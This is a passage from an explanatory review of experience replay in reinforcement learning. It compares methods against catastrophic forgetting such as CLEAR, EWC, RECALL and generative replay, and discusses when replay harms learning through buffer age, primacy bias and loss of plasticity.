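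The agent that trained only on replayed data kept improving at each task even while playing a different one. But it learned the keys puzzle slowly at first and finished with a much lower average. To investigate, Rolnick and colleagues inserted a fourth task at different points in the cycle. An agent trained on half new data learned this task equally well whether it appeared early or late. The agent trained only on replayed data did worse the later the task appeared, because the buffer was fuller and the new task made up a smaller share of it.

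CLEAR's default buffer held 450 million frames, half of the run's 900 million. Cutting the buffer to 5 million frames, or one in every 180 from the run, caused only slight forgetting. Rolnick and colleagues suspect that the agent overfitted to the few examples left in the buffer.

### The comparison with methods that protect weights

An agent can also resist forgetting without keeping old data. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most in earlier tasks:

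(λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value at the end of the old task, Fᵢ is an estimate of its importance, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Progress & Compress learns a new task first, then transfers what it learned into a network that holds the earlier tasks, using EWC to protect them. Both methods need a signal when the task changes.

Rolnick and colleagues compared them with CLEAR on six Atari games, using 75% new data for CLEAR and copying the network and settings from the earlier work on Progress & Compress. These are again averages over the whole of training:

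| Game | No protection | CLEAR | EWC | Progress & Compress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 346 | 427 | 549 | 455 |
| Krull | 5,512 | 8,845 | 5,353 | 7,025 |
| Beam Rider | 953 | 585 | 433 | 743 |
| Hero | 2,737 | 8,106 | 4,499 | 3,433 |
| Star Gunner | 1,065 | 992 | 704 | 1,262 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 754 | 1,223 | 640 | 925 |

CLEAR beat EWC in five of the six games and Progress & Compress in three, though its wins over Progress & Compress were larger than its losses. In two games it did worse than an agent with no protection against forgetting. That agent forgot a great deal but relearned each game quickly when it came round again, so its average score understates how badly it played in between. CLEAR's main advantage here is that it did at least as well overall as EWC and Progress & Compress, which were given more information.

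### When the old task never comes back

When tasks repeat in a cycle, the agent keeps getting fresh data from each one. The simulated cars in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead trained on each task only once, for 500,000 steps. They learned perpendicular parking first, then 25° diagonal, 50° diagonal and parallel parking.

The study compared PPO, SAC and Drama agents. PPO is on-policy and discards its data after each round of updates. SAC is off-policy and used a FIFO buffer of one million transitions. Drama learns a model of the environment and trains a PPO policy inside it.

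SAC was the only one of the three that didn't forget perpendicular parking soon after the first switch. It stayed good at the task until about step 1.25 million. Its buffer filled up at step one million, when half of the data came from perpendicular parking. Newer transitions then replaced that data, which fell to a quarter of the buffer by step 1.25 million and to none by 1.5 million. SAC therefore began to lose the skill while a quarter of its samples still came from the task.

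Drama could in principle have used its model of how a car moves for all four tasks. But the policy it trained inside that model was specific to the current task, and further training overwrote that policy, just as it overwrote ordinary PPO's.

When each episode used a randomly chosen task instead, all three agents reached about the same success rates as in training on one task at a time, so the networks had enough capacity for all four tasks. Reversing the task order produced the same pattern of forgetting, but the agents also did worse on the diagonal and perpendicular tasks, perhaps because they had started with parallel parking and learned behaviors that were hard to undo.

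PPO can't easily learn from old data, so the study tried EWC on it. PPO's success rate on each task fell by an average of 0.90 between the end of training on that task and the end of the sequence without EWC, and by 0.76 with the best EWC setting. Strengthening the EWC penalty did not reduce forgetting much further.

These algorithms differ in more than their use of replay, so comparing them can't show how much the buffer contributed. The timing of SAC's decline is better evidence, and it suggests keeping all past experience in the buffer as a remedy.

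### Old rewards can drown out new ones

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Replay-enhanced Continual Reinforcement Learning*, tested that remedy and found that it protected old tasks but impaired learning of new ones. They used *Continual World* (2021), a benchmark of ten simulated robot-arm tasks such as hammering a nail or closing a window. Agents in this benchmark normally empty their replay buffer when the task changes. Zhang and colleagues instead kept every transition and trained a SAC agent on all 100 ordered pairs of tasks, including each task followed by itself, with one million steps per task.

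At the end, the average success rate was 0.87 on the first task but only 0.44 on the second. In 31 of the 100 pairs, the agent never succeeded at the second task in its final tests, and in another 25 it succeeded less than half the time.

The problem was traced to the critic, the network that estimates the value of actions. In one pair of tasks, an agent with a shared critic scored 0.96 on the first task and zero on the second. Giving each task its own policy network made no difference, but giving each its own critic raised the score on the second task to 0.93.

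The likely cause is the scale of the rewards. Suppose the value of a typical action is 1,000 in an old task that the agent has mastered and 10 in a new one that it has barely begun to learn. If both estimates are off by 10%, the errors are 100 and 1, and the squared errors are 10,000 and 1. The critic then gets almost all of its training signal from the old task, even though both estimates are off by the same percentage.

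Zhang and colleagues' method, RECALL, corrects for this by giving the targets of each task their own scale. If y is the target, and m and d are the running mean and standard deviation of that task's targets, the critic trains on

(y − m) / d

Whenever these change to m′ and d′, RECALL adjusts the weights w and bias b of the critic's last layer so that its actual predictions stay the same:

w′ = (d / d′) · w

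b′ = (d · b + m − m′) / d′

Without this adjustment, every change of scale would disturb the values the critic had already learned.

Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *ARROW*, with six Atari games whose rewards differed by up to a factor of 1,000. Their agent struggled to learn games with small rewards until they set a fixed reward scale for each game, based on earlier training runs on that game alone. This works in an experiment, but not for an agent that doesn't know its future tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out that CLEAR had only been tested on tasks with comparable rewards.

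### Old data is a fixed record

Even when an agent keeps all of its old data, it can't try new actions in the old task. If the critic overestimates the value of an action missing from that data, the policy shifts toward that action. In the current task, the agent would soon take the action, see that it doesn't work, and correct the estimate. It can't do this in the old task, so training on the old data can itself damage the skill.

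This happened in a minority of the robot-arm pairs. In 13 of them, success on the first task fell by more than 0.1 during the second. The worst case was an agent that learned to pull a stick and then to push an object back, whose success rate with the stick fell by 0.32, to 0.58. Zhang and colleagues then let the agents collect new experience on the first task while learning the second. Forgetting nearly or completely disappeared in all 13 pairs, and the stick-pulling agent finished with a success rate of 0.90. Because these pairs were chosen for their poor results, a little of the improvement may be due to chance, but the improvement was large and consistent.

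An agent that has really moved on can't go back in this way, so RECALL copies its old behavior instead. At the end of each task, it runs the finished policy on the stored states and saves the action probabilities. While learning later tasks, it adds a loss for departing from them:

Σ π(a|s) · log(π(a|s) / π_old(a|s))

This technique is called policy distillation. It resembles CLEAR's policy cloning, but it gives the agent better behavior to copy, because RECALL stores what the agent would do after it finished learning the task, while CLEAR stores what the agent did when it collected each piece of experience, including its poor early attempts. The drawback is that RECALL requires knowing when a task ends. It also gives each task its own output layers.

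With both changes, the average success rate on the 100 pairs was 0.91 for the first task and 0.85 for the second. The agent scored below 0.5 on the second task in four pairs, compared with 56 before. On a sequence of all ten tasks, RECALL averaged 0.89, while plain replay of all past data averaged 0.26. When the agent went through the sequence twice, RECALL averaged 0.90 and plain replay 0.09.

Rescaling the targets made a larger difference than distillation. Distillation alone helped in some sequences and hurt in others, probably because it held back new learning. It helped consistently once the targets were on a common scale.

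A language model in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) also benefited from practicing old prompts with fresh answers, but not from replaying its old answers.

### How much old data does an agent need?

Meinert and colleagues object that replaying all past experience only replaces one problem with another, because the stored data keeps growing. RECALL's buffer of old data, for example, grows to 19 million transitions over a sequence of 20 tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tested ClonEx, a rival method that uses old data only to copy past behavior and stores 10,000 samples per task, or 200,000 in all. ClonEx stored about one percent as much data as RECALL and averaged 0.82 on that sequence, against RECALL's 0.90.

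*ACCRUE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly what a small memory is good for. It adds a small policy network and critic to a robot foundation model, a large network already trained on many robot tasks, to refine the movements that model proposes. In simulation, the robot learned to insert a peg, mesh gears and thread a nut, training for 500,000 steps on each. The agents that used replay kept the last 100 episodes of each finished task.

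One agent, which Kim and colleagues call ER, trained on these episodes with the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. Their own method, ACCRUE, trained its critic only on the current task. It used the old episodes to keep the policy network's outputs close to what they had been at the end of the previous task, by penalizing the squared difference. The table averages results over four task orders, with four runs of each. Forgetting is the average drop in success on earlier tasks by the end of the sequence.

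| Method | Final success | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.685 | 0.409 |
| ER | 0.626 | 0.516 |
| EWC | 0.603 | 0.224 |
| ACCRUE | 0.917 | 0.068 |

Ordinary replay did no better than no replay. In a second set of assembly tasks, forgetting was again about the same with ordinary replay (0.176) as without replay (0.175), and much lower with ACCRUE (0.054). The two successful agents in this section that trained on old data with the ordinary loss, CLEAR and RECALL, had millions of stored frames or transitions. Kim and colleagues argue that a hundred episodes cover too few situations for a critic to estimate the value of actions reliably, so training on its estimates for old tasks does damage. Training the agent to copy its old outputs doesn't depend on those estimates.

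Kim and colleagues also varied the number of stored episodes for one task order. ACCRUE's forgetting score was 0.192 with 10 episodes per task, 0.104 with 50, and 0.062 with 100, but rose to 0.083 with 200. They take this rise as a sign that more replay can be worse. That is doubtful, because the 100-episode setting scored 0.037 in another of their comparisons on the same tasks, so its two scores differ by as much as the rise from 100 to 200 episodes. The benefit of going from 10 to 100 episodes is much clearer.

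On a real robot, with only 20 stored episodes per task, ACCRUE completed every earlier task in at least 18 of 20 attempts. The real-robot test did not include ordinary replay for comparison. At each stage, the foundation model was also retrained on human demonstrations of all the earlier tasks, which is itself a form of replay. In simulation, keeping only 5% of such demonstrations raised ACCRUE's forgetting from 0.037 to 0.113.

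Adding a fixed amount of storage per task makes the total grow with the number of tasks. Alyahya and colleagues instead limited the total and asked how best to divide it. Their agent, ARROW, builds on DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment from replayed experience and trains its policy inside that model. ARROW splits the buffer into a FIFO half for recent data and a reservoir half for older data, each with room for about 262,000 observations. The reservoir stores data in chunks of 512 steps, so it holds only 512 chunks from all the tasks so far.

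On the six Atari games, ARROW forgot substantially less than DreamerV3 with a FIFO buffer of the same total size, and its earlier learning helped with new games about as much as DreamerV3's did. A SAC agent with the same amount of storage also forgot little, but only because it had learned little. Alyahya and colleagues did not test CLEAR because its smallest published buffer was about ten times larger than theirs.

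*Stable Continual Reinforcement Learning Via Diffusion-based Trajectory Replay* points out that stored data can also be a privacy risk. This hardly matters for Atari frames, but a household robot's buffer could contain images of the people in the home. A smaller buffer would hold fewer of these images but could still hold some. Alternatively, a trained model can generate similar experience so that the agent can discard the originals.

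## When does replaying old experience do harm?

Replay can slow or stop learning, even when the agent has only one task and plenty of storage. Old transitions come from behavior the agent has since abandoned. Training too often on early transitions can lock the network into a poor solution that later data doesn't correct. After enough updates, a network can also become worse at learning anything new, however good its data.

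### Large buffers delay new experience

After DQN, many agents used a buffer of one million transitions whatever the task. *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* (Zhang and Sutton, 2017) tested buffer sizes from 100 to one million on three tasks: navigating a small grid with walls, landing a spacecraft, and playing Pong. The agents used Q-learning and trained on ten transitions per step.

The clearest result came from the grid, where the agent used a table of values instead of a neural network. Each pair of state and action has its own entry in the table, so updating one entry can't overwrite another. The agent learned fastest with the smallest buffer, and learning slowed as the buffer grew to 100,000. At one million, learning sped up again but was still slower than with the smallest buffer. This was a special case because the buffer never filled up during the run.

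Zhang and Sutton explain the slowdown as a delay. If a full buffer holds m transitions and the agent draws one per step, the chance that it draws a new transition within k steps is

1 − (1 − 1/m)^k

A new transition has a 63% chance of being replayed within 100 steps if the buffer holds 100 transitions, and a 0.1% chance if it holds 100,000. The larger buffer replays each transition the same number of times on average, but later. If the new transition is the agent's first arrival at the goal, the agent's behavior takes longer to improve, and so does the data it collects.

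Their remedy, combined experience replay, puts the newest transition in every batch alongside nine random ones. With it, the table-based agents learned at similar speeds regardless of buffer size, and those with large buffers were slightly ahead. The harm here therefore came from the delay in replaying new transitions, not from replaying old ones.

With a neural network, very small buffers also hurt learning. On the grid, an agent with a buffer of 100 learned nothing, one with 10,000 learned quickly, and those with 100,000 or more never found the best route. The spacecraft agent did best with 1,000 and failed with 100,000 or more. Zhang and Sutton suggest a trade-off in which data from a larger buffer has fewer near-duplicates but is more outdated. Adding the newest transition helped agents with large buffers on both tasks but made little difference in Pong.

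### Buffer capacity and the age of the data

Enlarging a buffer adds variety and also keeps data for longer. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, varied these separately. They measured a transition's age as the number of updates since the agent collected it. In a full FIFO buffer,

age of the oldest transition = capacity × updates per new transition

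With DQN's usual settings, the oldest experience in the buffer is 1,000,000 transitions × 0.25 updates per transition = 250,000 updates old. The researchers varied the buffer's capacity and this age independently by changing how much experience the agent collected between updates.

The experiments used Rainbow, a DQN agent with several later improvements, on 14 Atari games with three runs per game. The table shows the median change in score compared with Rainbow's usual settings, rounded to the nearest percent. The columns give buffer capacity in transitions.

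| Oldest data (updates) | 100,000 | 316,000 | 1 million | 3.2 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | −75% | −77% | −77% | −72% | −55% |
| 2.5 million | −78% | −74% | −57% | −17% | +29% |
| 250,000 | −70% | −57% | 0% | +13% | +18% |
| 25,000 | −32% | +12% | +17% | not run | not run |

A larger replay buffer generally helped when the age of its oldest data stayed fixed, and younger data generally helped when the buffer size stayed fixed. But every agent made the same number of updates, so at the same buffer size, an agent whose oldest data was one-tenth as old collected ten times as much experience. Some of its advantage may have come from seeing more of the game.

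In the last column, however, the gain fell from 29% to 18% as the data became younger. Two games with rare rewards, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, caused this drop. Agents that trained only on data from their newest policies seemed unable to find those rewards.

### Why only some agents benefit from a larger buffer

Fedus and colleagues raised the replay buffer's capacity from one million to ten million for Rainbow and the original DQN. At a fixed replay ratio, Rainbow improved by 28.7% and DQN by 0.1%. When the age of the oldest data was fixed instead, Rainbow improved by 18.3% and DQN declined by 0.4%.

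The version of Rainbow used by Fedus and colleagues adds four components to DQN. They added each one to DQN separately, then removed each one from Rainbow, and tested the results on 20 games. Only n-step returns determined whether a larger buffer helped. Prioritized replay made no significant difference, although picking out useful transitions might seem more valuable in a larger buffer.

DQN's target contains one actual reward and an estimate of everything after it. An n-step target contains n actual rewards before the estimate. With n = 3, as in Rainbow, it is

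rₜ + γ · rₜ₊₁ + γ² · rₜ₊₂ + γ³ · max Q(sₜ₊₃, a)

In the experiments, older data harmed n-step returns less than one-step targets. In theory it should harm them more, because the second and third rewards depend on actions that an older policy chose, and Rainbow makes no correction for this.

One possible reason a larger buffer helps DQN with n-step targets is that these targets give less weight to the agent's own estimate, which could make training more stable. In a three-step target, the estimate is multiplied by γ³ rather than the larger γ. Fedus and colleagues tested this explanation by giving one-step DQN the same smaller factor, but a larger buffer still didn't help it.

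Noise may also explain why a larger buffer helps n-step agents more than DQN. A sum of several rewards varies more than a single reward, so n-step targets are more sensitive to changes in the buffer's contents. A larger buffer changes more slowly and covers more situations, which can steady learning. DQN's one-step targets vary less, so it would have less to gain. To test this, the team turned off sticky actions, a setting that makes the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action. With less randomness, n-step agents gained less from a larger buffer, and the difference grew with n. They still gained something, so noise explains only part of the effect.

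Whether a buffer counts as large depends on how long the agent trains and how quickly its behavior changes. Zhang and Sutton found that large buffers did harm, which seems to contradict the DQN result, but their largest buffer, at one million transitions, was the smallest in the DQN comparison. It could hold more than an entire run on the grid, while the Atari agents collected 200 million transitions.

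An agent can also keep a large buffer and sample less often from its oldest part. *WarpSAC* (2026), a method for training robots on large amounts of simulated data, samples recent transitions more often because they're more relevant to the current policy.

### When other agents are learning too

Old transitions become inaccurate when other agents are learning, because the reward and next state also depend on what those agents do. Suppose an opponent always fell for the same trick early in training. After the opponent learns to block the trick, the buffer still contains the earlier wins, and training on them makes the agent overestimate how well the trick works.

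Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) studied the same problem with teammates in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained teams of three or five soldiers to fight an equal number of enemies in the strategy game StarCraft. Each soldier was a separate Q-learning agent that saw only the area around it. The game's built-in program controlled the enemies, so only the teammates' behavior changed during training.

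One fix reweights old samples. The buffer stores the probability of the other agents' actions at the time, and the learner multiplies the loss for each sample by

(probability of those actions now) / (probability of those actions then)

If the teammates' actions had a probability of 0.5 when they were recorded and have a probability of 0.05 now, the sample counts for a tenth as much. This extends the correction for the agent's own old policy to the other agents' policies.

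The second fix gives the network two extra inputs, the number of training rounds so far and the current exploration rate, which Foerster and colleagues call a fingerprint. The network can then learn a low value for a situation when teammates acted at random and a higher value for the same situation once they are competent. Old samples stay useful because the network no longer has to assign a situation the same value at every stage of training.

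With ordinary networks, which saw only the current moment, the fingerprint improved results dramatically and reweighting improved them slightly. Using both was no better than using the fingerprint alone. Reweighting helped so little because the agents explored less and less, until only 2% of their actions were random. Most old samples then had tiny weights, so the agents learned from only a few of them.

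The fixes helped less in networks with a memory of the episode so far, and with three soldiers neither fix improved results. The teammates' erratic movements already gave these networks some evidence that a sample came from early in training. Even without a fix, agents did better with replay than without it in every comparison, so outdated teammates reduced the benefit of replay but did not eliminate it.

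### Overfitting to early experience

If a buffer keeps every transition, as DQN's does until it fills up, the agent replays early transitions more often than later ones. If an agent draws one transition per step over a million steps, it draws the one from step 1,000 about seven times on average, and the one from step 500,000 about 0.7 times. A higher replay ratio multiplies both numbers.

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. The damage can be severe. In one experiment, a SAC agent collected 100 transitions with a simulated four-legged robot and was then updated 100,000 times on those transitions alone. Afterward it trained normally, with one update per step, but it never recovered, even after almost a million new transitions.

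In a milder, more realistic test, an agent that made nine updates per step also did poorly on the same task. Nikishin and colleagues then gave its buffer to a new agent with random weights and the same settings. The new agent improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance, so the failed agent had collected good enough data but couldn't learn from it.

This suggests that resetting the network from time to time, while keeping the buffer, could help. Nikishin and colleagues gave all of SAC's networks new random weights every 200,000 steps. For an Atari agent, they reset only the last of five layers, because what the earlier layers had learned about the images was slow to relearn.

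The table gives SAC's average score over the middle half of results from ten simulated control tasks, with ten runs per task:

| Updates per step | No resets | Resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Without resets, the agent got steadily worse as replay increased, but with resets it did best at 32 updates per step. At one update per step, agents with resets scored lower than those without, though the margins of error overlap. Resets therefore help when replay is heavy, but an agent that replays lightly may be better off without them.

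Two standard ways to limit overfitting did not work. L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, did not rescue the agent that had trained on 100 transitions at any of the 11 strengths tested. In normal training, SAC's best score fell from 501 to 412 with L2 and to 219 with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

Overfitting may not be the full explanation. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) describes a rival explanation from 2024, in which value estimates diverge early because the first samples cover too few actions. An agent that trains 100,000 times on 100 transitions could fail for either reason. Resets would help in both cases, since they erase everything the network has learned, including bad value estimates.

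After a reset, SAC often regained its previous level within a few thousand steps because it could relearn from the buffer. In tests with another agent, Nikishin and colleagues also emptied the buffer at each reset, and the agent had to learn almost from scratch. A full reset erases what the agent has learned, so it's safe only if the buffer still covers every ability the agent needs. If an agent with a FIFO buffer had long since moved to a new task, a reset would erase the old skill completely and leave no data to relearn it from.

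### Losing the ability to learn

Replaying old data helps an agent avoid forgetting what it has learned, but it doesn't restore a lost ability to learn. An agent that has lost this ability, a condition called loss of plasticity, never becomes good at a new task that a fresh network could master.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) used an image-recognition test to separate forgetting from loss of plasticity, a decline in the ability to learn. A network learned to recognize five types of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. It kept training on all the images from earlier stages, so it had complete replay. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images, but after 40 types it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting would have made the network less accurate on the types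 it learned first, but its accuracy on a type didn't depend on when that type was introduced.

In another test, networks were trained on thousands of two-way classification tasks, such as telling cats from houses, one after another. The tasks did not get harder. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a linear model or worse.

Loss of plasticity doesn't require a replay buffer. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant to walk with PPO, which doesn't use one. The task never changed, but the ant's performance collapsed after about three million steps of improvement, and after 20 million the ant was failing in every episode. Most units in its network had become dormant, meaning almost never active. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that agents that learn values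 also lost the ability to learn good policies as they cycled through a series of Atari games.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, is a much gentler reset. It regularly replaces the least useful units with new random ones. Each new unit starts with outgoing weights of zero, so adding it doesn't change what the network computes. In the image test, the method replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates, and this eliminated the loss of plasticity. With a small amount of L2 regularization, it also kept the ant improving for all 50 million steps.

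Researchers can measure dormant units and large weights, but *AltNet* (2025) notes that the precise cause of plasticity loss is still unknown. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the damage from heavy replay is overfitting and how much is lost plasticity, both of which resets can relieve.

### Recent results on heavy replay

*R2R2* (2026) reports that standard off-policy algorithms usually make only one update per step to avoid overfitting, while recent methods often make about 20. Researchers accept this risk because new experience can be hard to collect, especially on a real robot.

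Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured what extra updates buy. They trained three algorithms on 12 simulated tasks and found that the amount of new data needed to reach a given score follows

D(σ) ≈ D_min + (β/σ)^α

where σ is the number of updates per step and D_min is a minimum that no amount of replay can remove. The constants α and β depend on the tasks and the target score. More updates reduce the need for data, with diminishing returns, and increase the computing cost.

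Raising the replay ratio (σ) works only with the right settings. Rybkin and colleagues found that the best batch size and learning rate both fall as σ rises. They explain that an agent trains on each transition an average of σ times the batch size, so smaller batches offset the extra repetition and reduce overfitting. A lower learning rate keeps the weights from growing too large, a problem they link to loss of plasticity. An agent that raises its replay ratio and changes nothing else may therefore do worse because its batch size and learning rate are too high. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) also found that small networks need smaller batches to avoid overfitting.

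Changes to the network can also make heavy replay safer, but the results vary. According to the survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), the CrossQ algorithm reached five updates per step without resets after its developers added a method that controls the size of the weights. *FIRE* (2026) notes that SAC with SimBa, a network design that also relies on normalization, had benefited from more than one update per step only when it was reset. *FIRE*'s own method of reinitializing the weights, which aims to preserve more of what the network has learned, matched or beat full resets. *AltNet* points out that full resets also cause sharp, temporary drops in performance, which could be dangerous on a physical robot. One alternative is to train several networks and reset one at a time.

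Resets have limits even in simulation. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* found that very heavy replay hurt a language model even with resets. Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC on three tasks with random noise in its observations, using one, four or eight updates per step. Methods that preserve plasticity, such as resets, improved the final results on the two harder tasks but not on the easiest. The advantage of resets grew with the noise on all three tasks. In the hardest settings, the main failure was a sudden divergence of the value estimates rather than a gradual loss of plasticity, and noise made this divergence more likely.

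## Can an agent generate old experience instead of storing it?

A trained network carries a trace of its old data in its weights, since it still gives the answers it learned. In 1995, Anthony Robins proposed a way to rehearse old material using only that trace, known as pseudo-rehearsal. Atkinson, McCane and colleagues (2018), in *Pseudo-Rehearsal*, describe how it works:

1. Before training on new data, make up some random inputs.
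2. Feed them to the network and record its outputs.
3. Train the network on the new data and the recorded pairs together.

The random inputs sample the function the network computes, and rehearsing them keeps this function from changing much. According to *Pseudorehearsal in actor-critic agents* (2017), pure noise was enough to remove almost all the interference in Robins's experiments.

The two-weight model from the first section shows a weakness of this method. The model learned input A = (1, 0), with target 1, which left its weights at (1, 0). Suppose it now trains on B = (1, 1), with target 0, and also rehearses random inputs whose two features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. If both parts count equally, the loss is

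(w₁ + w₂)² + (w₁ − 1)² + w₂²

The first term is the squared error on B. The other two together are the average squared change in the model's output for a random input. The loss is lowest at (2/3, −1/3), where the model predicts 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. Training on B alone left the prediction for A at 0.5, so the model now forgets less of A, but its prediction for B is wrong too. Rehearsing A itself would have led to (1, −1), which fits both. Rehearsing random inputs preserves the old function everywhere, including at inputs like B, where the old output was only a guess and needs to change.

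Random pixels almost never look like a picture, so rehearsing them preserves the network's outputs for inputs it will never receive.

### Random states can work in small problems

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-efficient Reinforcement Learning with Value-based Knowledge Consolidation*, used a form of pseudo-rehearsal to shrink the replay buffer on a single task. A DQN agent already has an older copy of itself, the target network, so they added a loss for departing from that copy's values:

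L = L_DQN + λ · Σₐ (Q(s, a; w) − Q(s, a; w⁻))²

L_DQN is the usual loss on transitions from the buffer. The sum runs over all actions in a sampled state s, and λ sets the balance between learning and remembering. Lan and colleagues raised λ gradually during training because an agent has learned little worth preserving at the start.

In one version, the agent generates states by drawing a random value for each state variable between the lowest and highest it has seen. Its buffer holds only 32 transitions, a single batch. On four control tasks with two to seven state variables, this agent outperformed DQN with a buffer of 10,000. On Mountain Car, one of these tasks, ordinary DQN with a buffer of 32 kept forgetting and relearning the best action for the same state, while the new agent retained it.

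Made-up states became less useful as the number of inputs grew. In simplified Atari games, they worked about as well as a large buffer in the two games with 400 inputs per state, but did significantly worse than stored states in those with 600 and 1,000. Lan and colleagues give a mathematical reason. If there are |S| possible states, then

loss on visited states ≤ |S| × average loss on random states

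If there are a million possible states, an average loss of 0.001 on randomly chosen states guarantees only that the loss on the states the agent visits is below 1,000.

For larger problems, the agent went back to using real states, stored in a smaller buffer. On five full Atari games, it stored 100,000 transitions instead of DQN's million, which cut the buffer from 7 GB to 0.7 GB. It did significantly better than DQN in three games and matched it in the other two.

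Some of that saving may have been possible anyway. In the simplified version of Seaquest, DQN scored 20.5 with 100,000 transitions and 21.4 with 10,000, so it didn't need the larger buffer. But the added loss did help in that game, raising the new agent's average score with 10,000 transitions from 19.8 to 27.9.

### A generator that imitates old data

Deep generative replay replaces random inputs with imitations of the old data. *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2017) pairs a solver, which does the task, with a generator. The generator is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones, so the images become more realistic.

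When a new task arrives, a new generator trains on a mixture of new inputs and images from the old generator. A new solver trains on the same mixture, with the loss

r · L(S(x), y) + (1 − r) · L(S(x′), S_old(x′))

Here x is a real input from the new task, y is its correct answer, x′ is a generated input, and r is the weight on the new task. The old solver supplies the answers for generated inputs, so the agent can discard all its past data.

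Shin and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, showing the solver two of the ten digits at a time. Without replay, the solver could recognize only the latest pair. Replaying random noise didn't help, even when the noise was labeled with the old solver's answers. With generative replay, the solver could recognize all ten digits nearly as well as one that replayed real images.

*An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a later variant, from 2020, that merges the generator into the main network and replays internal features instead of whole images.

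### Generated game screens

Atkinson and colleagues brought generative replay to Atari games with an agent called RePR. Reinforcement learning made this harder, because Q-learning's targets keep shifting and a GAN struggles to produce accurate game screens. RePR handles the shifting targets by learning each game in a separate network:

1. **Learn the game.** A fresh DQN trains on the new game alone for 20 million frames, with an ordinary replay buffer.
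2. **Transfer it.** A long-term network learns to copy the fresh network's values on real screens from the buffer. At the same time, it rehearses earlier games on generated screens.
3. **Update the generator.** A new GAN trains on real screens from the current game and on the old GAN's output. After T games, a share 1/T of its training data is real.

The loss for the second step, for one real screen s and one generated screen s′, is

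α · Σₐ (Q(s, a; θ) − Q(s, a; ψ))² + (1 − α) · Σₐ (Q(s′, a; θ) − Q(s′, a; θ_old))²

where θ stands for the long-term network's weights, ψ for those of the fresh network and θ_old for the long-term weights before this game. The main experiments used α = 0.55. Both sets of targets stay fixed during the transfer, which turns it into ordinary supervised learning.

The table gives average final scores from three runs, after the agents learned Road Runner, Boxing and James Bond in that order. Storage is what each method needs to keep between games.

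| Method | Road Runner | Boxing | James Bond | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network per game | 29,463 | 88 | 645 | n/a |
| No rehearsal | 0 | −13 | 619 | 0.007 GB |
| Real screens | 26,486 | 85 | 548 | 7.063 GB |
| RePR | 22,042 | 82 | 468 | 0.023 GB |
| 17,000 compressed real screens | 16,348 | 80 | 511 | 0.024 GB |
| EWC | 581 | −2 | 162 | 0.042 GB |

RePR averaged 80% of the scores from separate networks, while rehearsal on real screens averaged 90% but used about 300 times as much storage. That ratio overstates the generator's advantage, because the real screens could all be compressed to about 0.25 GB. When Atkinson and colleagues kept only as many compressed screens as would fit in the GAN's space, the agent still averaged about 75%. RePR's lead over that agent comes entirely from two games, Road Runner and, by a small margin, Boxing.

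EWC, which protects important weights, did badly here, but it performed about as well as RePR when the long-term network had to retain only a policy and keep it for less time.

Without the separate network for new games, the final Boxing score fell from 82 to 33. The agent also did worse when its long-term network learned new games from generated screens instead of real ones, scoring only 36 in Boxing and 184 in James Bond.

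### Do the generator's errors build up?

Each new generator learns about old tasks from the previous generator's output, so it may copy earlier mistakes and add its own. When RePR learns a sixth game, its screens from the first game come from a GAN four steps after the one trained on the real screens. If each step kept 95% of the important information, about 81% would remain after four.

For simple images, the loss can be much smaller than that. Shin and colleagues trained a solver on real handwritten digits, then trained four more in sequence, each from scratch and only on images produced by the previous generator and labelled by the previous solver. Accuracy fell from 98.81% for the first solver to 98.56% for the last. Performance dropped somewhat when they split photographs of house numbers into successive tasks, as they had done with the digits. They take this as a sign that the method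 depends heavily on the generator.

Game screens are even harder to generate. Atkinson and colleagues trained new networks from scratch to copy an expert's values, using either real or generated screens. With data from Road Runner alone, the network scored 27,133 on real screens and 15,343 on generated ones. With data from all three games, its Road Runner score was 23,660 on real screens and 747 on generated ones. Yet similar generated screens were good enough for RePR to keep playing Road Runner well. Its long-term network had already learned the game and only had to retain it, which evidently takes less accurate data than learning it from scratch.

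This tolerance did not hold on a longer sequence of games. Atkinson and colleagues added Pong, Atlantis and Qbert, and gave the agents larger networks. RePR gradually forgot the earlier games, while an otherwise identical agent that rehearsed real screens did not noticeably forget them, so the generator caused the forgetting. RePR forgot only modestly when its long-term network kept just the policy, perhaps because choosing the right action doesn't require exact values. But a policy alone lacks the value estimates an agent needs to keep learning an old game.

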